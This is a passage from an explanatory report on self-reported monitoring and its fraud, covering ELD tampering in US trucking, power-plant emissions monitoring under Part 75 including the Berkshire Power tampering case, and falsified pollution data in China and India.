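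A digital signature alone would not have prevented any of this, because a supplier that controls the signing key, or the software that selects what to sign, can alter the log before signing it. An American carrier could get its logs altered through the support desk of a supplier on a government list, whereas European drivers who wanted to defeat a tachograph had to find a criminal who sold interruptors or a fitter who took bribes.

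The trade magazine Overdrive wrote in August 2026 of a huge demand from carriers for such services. Disbrow told Transport Topics, an industry newspaper, that a carrier whose drivers work illegal hours can charge less than its competitors. Self-certification left honest suppliers competing for those carriers with suppliers that could offer these services.

### Why revoked devices came back

In early December 2025, FMCSA announced an overhaul of how it vets devices. Staff now check the applicant's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with the lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending devices. They then approve it, ask for more information, refer it for further review or refuse it. Makers still certify their own products, and FMCSA doesn't test them in a laboratory or on the road. Wiseman called the agency's involvement procedural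 rather than technical.

The agency had also begun revoking more devices. CCJ's *FMCSA moves against non-compliant ELDs* (2025) counts 14 revocations between mid-October and early December 2025, and an FMCSA notice (2025) adds four on 30 December. Overdrive's *FMCSA sidelines nine more ELDs in ongoing device registry cleanup* (2026) reports nine more in February, and Fleet Maintenance's *FMCSA removes twelve ELDs from Registered List* reports twelve on 20 May. Five more followed in August. On 12 November 2026, 133 devices left the list, the most ever removed at one time. FMCSA revoked 121 of them, and the suppliers withdrew the other 12.

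These counts are a poor measure of how much fraud the agency stopped, because a device may have anywhere from a handful of users to thousands. FMCSA also revokes devices for reasons other than fraud, such as failing to meet the specification, and it has reinstated at least one. The November figure doesn't show that the new vetting failed, since FMCSA may have listed many of those devices before the overhaul.

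Revoking a device may also leave its software in use under another name. Zach Meiborg, who owns a trucking company and campaigns against ELD fraud, said that a supplier whose device is revoked will "copy and paste their code" and start a new company the following week. Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, reports that dozens of registered devices may run on the same software platforms, so a flaw or a hidden editing function can survive when FMCSA removes one of them. Manufacturers use the term white labelling for this practice, in which one company develops a product and others sell it under their own brands.

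White labelling makes a list of brand names a poor tool for enforcement, though it is legal and common in many industries, and shared software doesn't prove shared fraud. Names multiply easily. The twelve devices removed in May included two, MTL ELD and USPower ELD, from a single company. A device that FMCSA had revoked earlier that month had previously carried a different model number and identifier, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Removes More Than a Dozen ELDs From Registered List*. An agency that compared the devices' code would find copies that a check of contact details and photographs can miss.

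Revocation is also a mild penalty for the carrier. CCJ's *Five more ELDs lose certification from FMCSA* explains that customers of a revoked supplier must go back to paper logs or logging software and have up to 60 days to install another registered device. A carrier that had been using its device to cheat can therefore spend up to two months using the records that ELDs replaced, then choose any registered supplier, including the old one if it has relaunched by then.

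The GHOSTRUCK Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would allow only people physically in North America to edit or annotate ELD records, according to FleetOwner's *GHOSTRUCK Act introduced to strengthen ELD record oversight* (2026). Danielle Chaffin of the software company Revenova, who reviewed dozens of suppliers, wrote that most were foreign-owned or operated outside the United States. The bill could bring more of the people who edit logs within reach of American courts. It would not stop an editor in Texas from erasing the same hours, and FMCSA would need a way to tell where an editor was, because an edit that leaves no trace doesn't show who made it or from where.

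### Independent certification, as in Canada

The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main trade body for carriers, wants FMCSA to stop relying on device makers' own certificates. Its November 2026 report, described in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026), makes six recommendations. ATA believes FMCSA could carry out three of them fairly quickly without new regulations. The central proposal is independent certification on the Canadian model, which the Alliance also supports, according to Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification*.

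In Canada, an accredited outside body must test an ELD against the national technical standard before a carrier may use it to comply with the law. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of tampering in Canada and the United States, so the case for the Canadian system rests on reasoning about what testers could detect. They would probably notice missing encryption, or an edit that overwrote the original entry. Testing would also make it slower and more expensive for a supplier to relaunch a device under a new name, because it would have to pass again each time.

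But testers examine one version of a product at one time. A supplier could submit honest software, obtain the certificate and then install an update, or leave the certified software alone and have its support staff alter the database behind it. Certification therefore excludes bad devices better than it detects bad suppliers. ATA's policy addresses this weakness by also calling for auditing and monitoring of registered devices. The NTSB's audit log would help if the supplier could not rewrite it too, for instance because a copy of each entry went straight to FMCSA.

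Since 1 April 2026, without waiting for a new certification system, inspectors have separated ordinary false logs, such as a driver's wrong entry, from logs falsified by tampering with the device (Dills 2026, *ELD-tampering out-of-service orders*). An inspector who finds tampering must order the driver off the road for ten hours. The separate category should produce better statistics. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that inspectors recorded 58,382 violations for falsified logs in 2025, but that total combines drivers' wrong entries with suppliers' tampering.

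### Do carriers that tamper have more crashes?

The new category made possible a study that the Alliance published in December 2026. The Alliance's annual inspection campaign, International Roadcheck, focused on ELD tampering from 12 to 14 May 2026. Researchers combined the campaign's American inspections with two years of carriers' crash records and inspection results, then compared the carriers cited for tampering against the rest.

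The cited carriers had an estimated crash rate 55.7 per cent higher than the others, according to Lockridge's *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (2026). FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026) reports that inspectors also ordered the cited carriers' drivers off the road in 7.31 per cent of cases, compared with 3.42 per cent for the others. The campaign covered 54,575 inspections across North America, but the study used only the American ones.

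The Alliance warns that the association it found does not show that tampering caused the crashes. Tired drivers may well crash more often, but a carrier that pays for false logs may also neglect its brakes or hire inexperienced drivers. The National Academies cite substantial evidence that larger carriers comply better with safety rules, so if the two groups differ in size, that could explain part of the gap unless the analysis controlled for it.

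The way inspectors find tampering could distort the comparison in either direction. If they look harder at carriers with bad crash records, they will find more tampering there, and the link will look stronger than it is. But tampering often goes undetected, so the comparison group must include some carriers that tampered. If tampering does raise the risk of a crash, including them makes the difference look smaller. The gap in off-road orders may be partly circular, since tampering itself now leads to such an order.

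FMCSA reported a similar association for individual drivers in 2026. Those with an hours violation were 66.4 per cent more likely to be involved in a crash than those without one, according to CCJ's *FMCSA stops short of saying 2020 HOS changes caused more crashes*. Both findings give inspectors a good reason to look closely at a carrier caught tampering, whether or not the tampering caused its crashes, but they don't show how many crashes accurate logs would prevent.

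### What the mandate did to safety

The introduction of ELDs is a better test of cause and effect, because it changed the recorder for some carriers and not for others. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, used data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018. Many large carriers had installed ELDs years before the deadline, so the researchers used eight of them as a control group and compared them with small carriers, most of which had waited, to see how each group changed. General changes in traffic or freight should affect both groups, so the comparison removes them.

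The mandate clearly improved compliance with the limits on hours. Carriers with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer hours violations afterwards, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' own account in MHL News of an earlier version of the study, shows the change in stages. Inspectors found an intentional violation in 10.6 per cent of inspections of independent owner-operators before the mandate, 8.0 per cent under light enforcement, and 6.0 per cent after penalties increased in April 2018. The share then levelled off, probably because inspections were too rare to deter everyone.

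Safety did not improve in the same way. The earlier version compares weekly averages for roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018:

| Change from 2017 to 2018 | Independent owner-operators | Carriers with 2–6 trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-driving violations | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
| Crashes | +11.6% | Similar rise | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

Weekly violations for unsafe driving, which includes speeding, following too closely and changing lanes often, rose from 248 to 356 among owner-operators. If they had risen only as fast as among large carriers, the 2018 figure would have been about 264, and the actual figure was about 35 per cent higher than that. The published study puts the increase for single-truck carriers at 26 per cent. It concludes that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to those of large carriers and may have risen. In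 2015 the Department of Transportation had forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

The researchers attribute this to drivers making up for lost time. Most drivers are paid by how much they deliver. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles a day by driving for 12 hours, one hour over the limit, at 55 miles an hour. If an accurate log cuts the day to 11 hours, the driver must average 60 miles an hour to earn the same. The ELD correctly records full compliance, although the faster driving may be more dangerous than the extra hour was. Criminologists use the term offence displacement when people commit less of a monitored offence and more of another.

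The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on hours. Overdrive reported that owner-operators averaged 154 crashes a week before the mandate and 160 after strict enforcement began, a rise of only 4 per cent. The size of the increase thus depends on which months one compares. The researchers adjusted for freight volume and the number of registered carriers, but neither directly measures the miles that small carriers drove. There is good evidence that crashes didn't fall as the government had hoped, but only tentative evidence that they rose.

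In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, an industry analyst accepted the findings on crashes but objected that speeding violations had fallen. Carriers often buy ELDs as part of a system that also reports a truck's speed to the office, and drivers who know this slow down. Both findings may be right, because an independent owner-operator has no office to report to, and the study found the largest increase in unsafe driving among owner-operators.

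An FMCSA report to Congress, described in FreightWaves' *DOT*, said that the share of inspections with at least one hours violation fell from 1.19 per cent in December 2017 to about 0.77 per cent in December 2021. But the government changed the hours rules in 2020 and granted exemptions from them, and Overdrive's *FMCSA punts on ELDs' safety effectiveness in Congressional report* says that the agency could not separate the effect of the devices from the effect of these changes. The fall in violations is also uncertain evidence of better behaviour, because inspectors find many violations by reading the logs. If a supplier erases a driver's excess hours and the inspector misses it, the inspection counts towards the improvement.

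## Emissions monitors at American power plants

A continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) measures the pollution leaving a power plant's chimney, or stack. The plant owns, maintains and calibrates the system, and reports its readings to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress required these systems in 1990 as part of the Acid Rain Program, which caps sulphur dioxide (SO2) emissions from American power plants. The programme covered 3,236 generating units at 1,135 plants in 2023, according to EPA's *Progress Report*.

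Under the monitoring rules, known as Part 75, a power plant must report an emissions figure for every hour it runs, even when its monitor is broken. The longer and more often the monitor fails, the higher the figure the plant must report for the missing hours. The truck rules, by contrast, let a driver whose tachograph card breaks drive for 15 days without one.

### From the stack to the quarterly report

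EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) describes the equipment. In the most common design, a probe draws gas from the stack, and a pump sends it along a tube to an analyser in a climate-controlled shelter. The analyser measures the concentration of SO2 in parts per million (ppm). A separate monitor in the stack measures the gas flow. Both instruments must take a reading at least once every 15 minutes. A computer averages the readings for each hour, calculates the mass of SO2 emitted and stores the result.

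Neither instrument measures mass directly. The computer multiplies the two readings:

M = k × C × Q

Here M is the mass of SO2 in pounds per hour, C is the concentration in ppm, and Q is the gas flow in standard cubic feet per hour (a standard cubic foot is a cubic foot at a fixed temperature and pressure). A standard cubic foot of pure SO2 weighs about 0.166 pounds, so k is 0.166 divided by a million.

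Suppose a large coal unit emits 60 million cubic feet of gas in an hour and the analyser reads 400 ppm of SO2. The gas contains 24,000 cubic feet of SO2, which weighs 3,984 pounds, or about two US tons. An analyser that reads 5 per cent low would under-report emissions by about 200 pounds an hour, or about 800 tons over 8,000 hours of operation. A flow monitor that reads 5 per cent low would have the same effect.

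Coal units must use this method for SO2. Operators of units that burn oil or gas may instead measure how much fuel they burn and have its sulphur content analysed.

### How the rules test the monitors

Every day that a unit runs, the plant tests its analyser with two gases of known concentration, one at or near zero and the other high on the scale. An SO2 reading passes if it is wrong by no more than 5 per cent of the span, which is roughly the highest concentration the monitor is set up to measure. With a span of 1,000 ppm, the analyser could pass while wrong by 50 ppm, an eighth of the 400 ppm in the example. The daily test therefore catches a broken analyser more reliably than a biased one. Each quarter the plant also tests the analyser at three concentrations.

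Testers can't supply a flow monitor with a known flow of stack gas, so its daily test uses an artificial signal. Each quarter the computer also compares the flow with the unit's electrical output. If a 500-megawatt unit produced 120,000 cubic feet of gas per megawatt-hour when testers last checked it, it should produce roughly the same now. A large unit fails if its hourly ratios differ from the earlier ratio by more than 15 per cent on average, or 10 per cent if the plant has corrected the flow data for bias. The comparison would expose an operator who lowered the flow reading by 25 per cent, but probably not one who lowered it by 5 per cent.

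The most demanding check is the relative accuracy test audit, in which testers put their own instruments in the stack and compare their readings with the plant's. Plants whose monitors come within 7.5 per cent of the testers' readings need this test once a year, and others need it twice. The plant usually hires the testing company. A reform in India changed this arrangement for pollution auditors. The plant also chooses the date and must give the authorities at least 21 days' notice, so its staff know well in advance when the testers will come.

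If the test shows that a monitor reads low by more than the scatter in the measurements can explain, the plant must multiply its later readings by a correction factor:

Bias adjustment factor = 1 + d / m

Here d is the average shortfall and m is the monitor's average reading. If the reference instruments average 400 ppm and the plant's monitor averages 388, the factor is 1 + 12/388, or about 1.03. The plant then adds 3 per cent to every reading until the next test. If the monitor reads high, the plant can't lower the readings to match, so it has to pay for the overstated emissions until it repairs the monitor.

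The plant sends its hourly data to EPA within 30 days of the end of each quarter. EPA's software checks the file before and after submission, and a serious error keeps the data out of the official database until someone resolves it. EPA also runs occasional electronic audits for particular problems, and a separate program identifies plants that may need a visit, such as those with long outages or many failed calibrations. EPA (2023) also sets out a procedure for desk audits, in which its staff email questions to a plant and invite the state's monitoring specialist to take part.

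State and local agencies carry out most inspections on site. In the simplest, an inspector examines the equipment and records and watches a daily calibration. In the most thorough, the agency tests the monitor itself, but not every agency has the equipment or expertise to do this.

Each plant must name a designated representative, who certifies that every quarterly report is complete and accurate. This makes it harder for a company to blame a false report on an anonymous technician. Truck workshops could shift blame in this way when several fitters shared the same seals.

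### Why a broken monitor costs money

If a missing hour counted as zero emissions, an operator could defeat all these tests by switching off the monitor. Part 75 prevents this by making the plant fill every gap with a substitute value. The plant must also substitute values when a monitor has failed a test or missed a test deadline, because the rules treat its readings as invalid. It can avoid substitution by using an approved backup monitor or an official reference method, which gives it a reason to buy a spare monitor.

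The substitute value depends on how long the gap lasts and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of operating hours for which it has produced valid data. The table shows the SO2 rules in force in August 2026, taken from *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The last column applies them to the coal unit above, using invented figures: the hours before and after the gap average 400 ppm, the 90th percentile of recent readings is 480 ppm, the 95th percentile is 520 ppm, the maximum is 700 ppm, and the highest concentration the unit could produce is 2,000 ppm.

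| Availability | Length of gap | Substitute concentration | Tons reported per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after | 2.0 |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile, whichever is higher | 2.4 |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after | 2.0 |
| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher | 2.6 |
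| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest recent reading | 3.5 |
| Under 80% | Any | Highest potential concentration | 10.0 |

"Recent" means the last 720 hours of valid data. In this example, a plant with a reliable monitor would report about 115 tons for a 48-hour gap, while a plant whose monitor was available less than 80 per cent of the time would report about 478. Actual emissions may be about 96 tons in both cases.

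The computer follows similar steps to fill gaps in flow data, except that it uses only those of the last 2,160 valid hours in which the unit was producing a similar amount of power. If both monitors fail, the plant multiplies one substitute value by the other, so the overestimates compound.

The mild treatment of short gaps leaves some room for abuse. Suppose a plant expects three hours of high emissions while it restarts a faulty scrubber, the equipment that removes SO2 from the gas. If it took the monitor out of service for those hours, the rule would fill the gap with the average of the clean hours immediately before and after. A plant that runs all year could lose more than 400 hours of data and still report 95 per cent monitor availability.

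Part 75 partly closes this loophole. A plant with a scrubber may use the ordinary substitute values only if its operating data show that the scrubber was working properly during the gap. Otherwise it must report the highest potential concentration. The designated representative must also certify that the scrubber was working, according to the rule's text in J. J. Keller's *Units with add-on emission controls*. But the operating data come from the plant's own instruments, so a dishonest operator might falsify them too.

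Substitution penalizes operators for missing data, but it doesn't correct a false reading that passes the tests. An operator who wants to hide high emissions therefore has more to gain from biasing the monitor than from breaking it.

### How readings become payments

A plant must hold one allowance for each ton of SO2 it emits in a year. The government issues a limited number of allowances, and plants can buy, sell or save them. In the example above, every hour of operation uses two allowances. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) explains that allowances have a consistent value only if emissions are measured accurately. If a plant under-recorded its emissions, it could sell the spare allowances to another plant, which would use them to emit more.

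A plant without enough allowances must pay a penalty without waiting for EPA to demand it, and must also give up future allowances to cover the shortfall. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) sets the penalty at $5,053 for each excess ton emitted in 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. EPA doesn't have to prove intent or persuade a court to set a fine, which removes much of the uncertainty that weakened the penalties for truck drivers.

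According to EPA's *Progress Report* (2023), every facility in the Acid Rain Program and six related trading programmes held enough allowances in 2022. The figures date from each programme's deadline and may not include data that plants later corrected. More importantly, they compare allowances with reported emissions, so a plant that falsified its readings would also count as compliant.

Compliance with the SO2 programme had also become very cheap. The lowest successful bid at EPA's annual auction for an allowance usable the same year was $36.20 in 2010 (EPA, *2010 SO2 Allowance Auction*) and 35 cents in 2014 (EPA, *2014 SO2 Allowance Auction*). At those prices, the plant that under-reported by 800 tons would have saved about $29,000 in 2010 and $280 in 2014. A plant that ran short could buy more allowances for almost nothing, so the $5,000 penalty was mostly a risk for plants that forgot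 to buy them.

The low price of allowances made cheating hardly worthwhile, but it also weakened the rule on missing data. Substitute data give operators a financial reason to keep a recorder reliable only while the recorded quantity has a meaningful price. In the 48-hour example, the plant with the unreliable monitor reports about 382 tons more than it emits. The extra allowances would have cost about $13,800 in 2010 but only $134 in 2014.

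SO2 emissions from power plants under EPA's programmes nevertheless fell by 93 per cent between 1995 and 2022, to 852,000 tons, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024). Monitors that read 5 or 10 per cent low could account for only a small part of that fall. The figures don't show how much of the decline resulted from trading, since other rules and the shift from coal to gas also reduced emissions.

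The basic duties continued in 2026. EPA's *Key Program Dates & Contacts* lists 30 January as the deadline for reports on the last quarter of 2025, and EPA (2026) scheduled the 34th allowance auction for 31 March.

### How Berkshire Power deceived its auditors

Plants must also obey the limits in their operating permits, and buying SO2 allowances doesn't exempt them from those limits. One such permit limit led to the best-documented case of monitor fraud at an American power plant.

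The Berkshire Power Plant, a natural gas plant in Agawam, Massachusetts, had a permit that limited its hourly emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help to form smog. By 2010 its pollution controls were deteriorating, and repairing them would have meant shutting down and losing revenue. According to the federal charges in *United States of America v. Berkshire Power Company, LLC* (2016), staff adjusted the emissions monitors instead of making the repairs. The plant's owner and its management company both pleaded guilty.

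From early 2009, staff regularly set the NOx monitor about 0.5 ppm too low and the oxygen monitor about 0.5 percentage points too low. The oxygen reading matters because extra air dilutes exhaust gas and makes it look cleaner. Regulators therefore correct NOx readings to a standard oxygen level, usually 15 per cent for gas turbines:

Corrected NOx = measured NOx × (20.9 − 15) / (20.9 − measured oxygen)

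Dry air is 20.9 per cent oxygen. A falsely low oxygen reading makes the exhaust seem less diluted, which lowers the corrected NOx. If the true values are 3.5 ppm of NOx and 15 per cent oxygen, the corrected figure is also 3.5 ppm. If both monitors are set low and read 3.0 ppm and 14.5 per cent, the corrected figure is 3.0 × 5.9 / 6.4, or about 2.8 ppm, so the two small adjustments together hide a fifth of the NOx.

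The bias was small and constant enough not to trigger alarms, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Former Berkshire Power Manager Sentenced For Conspiring to Tamper*. When the plant's problems worsened, managers told staff to lower the oxygen reading by another 0.2 points. Staff sometimes removed the extra bias for the daily calibration and restored it afterwards.

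In July 2009, a manager also told the technician to restore the correct settings before the annual audit. An outside company tested the monitors under the supervision of state officials, and the monitors passed. Shortly afterwards, the technician made them read low again. Staff did the same in 2010. Neither test led to a bias adjustment, because the monitors had no bias when they were tested.

The designated representative didn't prevent the fraud either. The person who held that role was the plant's general manager, who had ordered the tampering.

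Employees of Wood Group, the contractor that ran the plant day to day, carried out the tampering, which stopped in March 2011. Wood Group led the disclosure to the authorities, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Agree to Plead* (2016). Its successor company received a civil settlement partly because it had come forward and cooperated.

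The three companies agreed to pay a total of $8.5 million, an amount that also covered false statements to the regional grid operator about whether the plant was available to generate power. The operations manager received 30 months' probation and a $5,000 fine. The technician received a year's probation, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, reported in *Former Berkshire Power Technician Sentenced*. One of the plant's contracts could pay it up to $26 million a year just for being available. The charges don't show how much of that income depended on the tampering, so we can't tell whether the tampering would have been profitable without the disclosure.

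Other American prosecutions for tampering have involved factories. An indictment accused a plywood maker of tampering with monitors that measure the opacity of smoke, and in 1995 a federal court ruled that the indictment did charge federal crimes (Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Louisiana Pac. Corp* (1995)). In 2014 a powerhouse employee at an Alaska seafood plant agreed to plead guilty to tampering with pollution controls. The charges included altering the readings on water meters with a makeshift tool (Shedlock's *Fishing plant powerhouse operator charged with Clean Air Act violation* (2014)).

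### Comparing the stack with the fuel

Fuel records provide a cross-check on the monitors, because nearly all the carbon in the fuel leaves the stack as carbon dioxide (CO2). Each ton of carbon produces about 3.67 tons of CO2, so an operator can calculate a plant's CO2 from the amount of coal burned and its carbon content, without the stack monitors. The comparison also helps check the SO2 figure, since the computer uses the same flow reading to calculate both gases.

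Ackerman and Sundquist (2008), in *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets*, compared fuel-based estimates for 2004 with an EPA database that relied largely on stack readings. The national totals differed by 3.5 per cent, but those for individual plants differed by an average of 16.9 per cent. Some of the gap came from different accounting methods, for instance at plants that also sell heat. Quick (2014), in *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants*, found differences of about 10.8 per cent in either direction at individual plants and concluded that the fuel records were more accurate.

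Many stack readings were higher than the fuel-based estimates, so these differences are not evidence of fraud. They do limit what the cross-check can detect. A plant that understated its flow by 5 per cent would be hard to distinguish from one that reported accurately when ordinary differences are twice as large.

Quick also found that the differences varied with the method used to certify the flow monitors, which had long been disputed. In the 1990s, power companies complained that their flow monitors read too high, so they had to surrender more allowances. They blamed the official reference test. When gas swirled in the stack, as it often does, the test's standard probe could count some of the sideways movement as upward flow. The test could also miss the slower gas near the walls. A monitor calibrated against the test would reproduce these errors.

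In 1999 EPA approved alternative methods of measuring gas flow that account for its direction and for the slower gas near the stack walls. The companies had a sound technical argument, but they also had a financial reason to look for errors that raised their readings and ignore those that lowered them. Cornish mine owners had similarly objected to features of Watt's counter that increased their bills. The choice of methods fixed a real error, but it also let each plant use whichever gave the lowest reading.

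Fuel records are less useful for estimating other pollutants. The sulphur in coal sets an upper limit on a plant's SO2 emissions, but if the plant has a scrubber, actual emissions depend on how well it works. NOx is even harder to estimate, because much of it forms from nitrogen in the air, in amounts that depend on the flame and the pollution controls, so no one could have determined Berkshire's NOx emissions from its fuel records.

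### Why so few cases?

One well-documented case among more than a thousand plants could mean that fraud is rare or that detection is poor. As with the British tachograph convictions, the number of known cases depends on how often fraud is discovered. Nobody has measured how often insiders expose it, but at a hypothetical rate of one fraud in a hundred, one known case would suggest about a hundred frauds, at nearly a tenth of the plants.

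The Berkshire case is evidence that tampering is poorly detected. The plant's monitors passed two supervised audits during more than two years of tampering, and a company involved in the fraud disclosed it. Chinese authorities have caught many more plants falsifying their monitors, but the difference may partly reflect how hard each country's inspectors look.

Outdoor air monitors also provide evidence that a predictable schedule can change behaviour. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) studied parts of the United States where the authorities measured particle pollution only once every six days, on dates published in advance. Daily satellite data showed that pollution was about 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. Local governments also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that they helped to reduce pollution when it was being measured.

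Zou's study covered outdoor air monitors, usually run by state and local agencies, so it is not evidence about stack monitors. It also did not find falsified readings, since the air really was cleaner on the monitored days. Stack monitors have no scheduled off-days on which a plant could pollute more. The reference test is scheduled, however, and Berkshire took advantage of that.

There are also good reasons to think large-scale fraud on SO2 is uncommon. Allowances are cheap, so a plant would gain little by underreporting. Fuel records would expose a gross understatement at a plant without a scrubber, and tampering at a large plant usually needs the cooperation of several people who could report it. These reasons are weaker for NOx, especially at a plant that must choose between breaking an hourly limit and losing revenue.

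EPA may have received evidence of Berkshire's fraud long before the disclosure, because plants report their daily calibration results. A monitor that nobody has tampered with should read a little high on some days and a little low on others, but Berkshire's staff kept theirs reading low. Suppose that an untampered monitor's oxygen readings typically miss the true value by 0.2 percentage points in either direction. The average error over 90 daily tests should be within about 0.04 points of zero. An average of 0.5 points below zero would be an obvious anomaly, even if the monitor had passed all 90 tests.

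## Emissions monitors in China and India

Power plants and factories in China and India have stack monitors much like those in the United States. But in both countries, the monitors were installed before the authorities had decided how to check the readings or what to do about high ones.

### China's monitors and the 2014 limit

In 2007 China's environment ministry ordered certain plants, mainly large emitters, to install and operate continuous monitors. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, report that at first local environmental bureaus took too little part in testing the monitors, responded to the data in very different ways and lacked the capacity for thorough inspections. The government required 14,410 firms to upload hourly readings to a public website for their province from the end of 2013, so outsiders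 could examine them too.

Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than penalties for exceeding the emissions limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fine is 100,000 yuan for exceeding the limit and 50,000 for falsification. A plant would then save 50,000 yuan by hiding an excess instead of reporting it, even if it were certain to be caught, unless the authorities could also prove the excess, which is harder without an accurate record.

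On 1 July 2014 China tightened its limit on SO2 from existing coal plants. The maximum concentration fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country, and to 50 in "key regions", a group of 47 populous and heavily polluted cities. Karplus and her colleagues compared the plants' readings before and after that date with measurements from a NASA satellite, which plant managers could not alter.

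The satellite measures all the SO2 in the air above an area, whatever its source. The researchers therefore drew a circle of 35 km radius around each plant and kept only the 35 plants that had at least half of the power-generating capacity in their circle. They estimated the changes in logarithms, and the table converts those estimates into percentages.

| Change after July 2014 | Plants' own monitors | Satellite |
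|---|---|---|
| All 35 isolated plants | −31% | −17% |
| Plants outside key regions | −28% | −19% |
| Plants in key regions | −40% | No change |

Outside the key regions, the satellite and monitor data broadly agree. The satellite data should show a smaller fall, because other emitters in the circle did not have to meet the new limit. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70 per cent of the local capacity, both datasets showed a fall of about 24 per cent.

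In the key regions, where the limit was strictest, the monitors recorded the largest fall and the satellite showed none. If the satellite had detected the same share of the fall the monitors recorded there as it did elsewhere, it would have shown a fall of about 28 per cent. A fall that large is unlikely, because the margin of error for the satellite estimate runs from a 17 per cent fall to a 22 per cent rise.

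However, the sample from key regions is small, at only 190 of the 901 monthly observations, equivalent to about seven plants. The fall in the monitors' readings there could be anywhere from 4 to 62 per cent. Both sources are compatible with a modest real improvement.

### What else could explain the gap?

Falsified readings are one explanation. Another is that plants shifted production to dirtier units that had no monitor, in which case every reading would be accurate but much of the pollution would go unmeasured. The monitors also recorded the concentration of SO2 rather than its mass, so a plant that burned more coal could report a lower concentration while emitting as much as before. Karplus and colleagues argue that concentration is a good proxy for mass once their method accounts for each plant's characteristics.

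Neighbouring factories might have increased their emissions and cancelled out the plants' reductions. The researchers found no significant change at other firms within 35 km, but they relied on those firms' own monitors, whose readings could also have been falsified. Winter heating doesn't explain the gap, since the results were similar when the researchers excluded the winter months.

More direct evidence of misreporting comes from gaps in the data. Plants sometimes stopped reporting, for 19 days on average, saying that their pollution controls were not working properly. After these gaps, reported compliance improved substantially in key regions but changed little elsewhere. Managers may have used the gap to adjust the monitor, but a plant that had repaired its scrubber would show the same improvement.

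Many plants clearly did not falsify their readings to appear compliant. In key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit fell from 100 per cent to about half when the new limit took effect, and nearly half of the plants there still had not complied in June 2016. The researchers conclude that manipulation was far from universal but may have increased where compliance was expensive or difficult. Their comparison can help a regulator decide where to investigate, but it cannot identify which individual plants falsified their readings.

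### Inspections and carbon consultants

Inspectors on the ground can identify individual offenders. In 2017 the environment ministry reported problems at more than 3,100 of the 8,500 firms it inspected in 18 cities, or about 36 per cent. Most of the firms were not power plants, and a firm can break environmental rules without falsifying its readings, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many power plants tampered with their monitors or to compare them with American plants.

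Since January 2017, Chinese courts have been able to treat a major polluter's tampering with its automatic monitors as a crime, normally punishable by up to three years in prison. This corrects the old imbalance in penalties, at least when prosecutors can prove who did the tampering.

China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021 and at first covered only power companies, gave those companies a new reason to cheat. They calculated their CO2 emissions mainly from the amount of coal they burned and its carbon content. A company that had not tested its coal had to assume a high carbon content, much as an American plant must report high emissions when its monitor fails. The rule encouraged companies to test their coal, but it also meant they could gain by faking a low result.

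In March 2022 the ministry publicly accused four consulting and testing firms of misconduct that included altering test reports and preparing false coal samples. Fuel records are therefore a useful cross-check on stack monitors only if the plant and its consultants can't falsify them too. National monitoring regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 apply to both polluters and the companies that provide monitoring services.

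### When air stations became automatic

Chinese local governments also had a reason to falsify pollution data. The central government rewarded them for meeting its air quality targets, but they reported their own results, as the economist Guojun He explains in VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). Their readings came from outdoor air stations.

China then automated the monitoring, on different dates in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after each city's switch. Automating the monitors would not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump suggests that the earlier figures were too low. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher.

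The jump was widespread. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, which published the study, the estimated change was positive in more than 70 per cent of cities, and the increase was statistically significant in 33 of them. The average increase was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre.

A new instrument might read higher than the old method, producing a jump even if the earlier reports were honest. But Greenstone and colleagues also found that under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. Dirty air might affect some instruments more than others, but a purely technical difference wouldn't obviously depend on a city's income.

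Residents had apparently been protecting themselves too little because they believed the false official figures. Online searches for face masks and air filters, which strongly predict purchases, increased after automation.

### Gujarat's auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the auditor was the weak point in pollution monitoring. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its pollution and then reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

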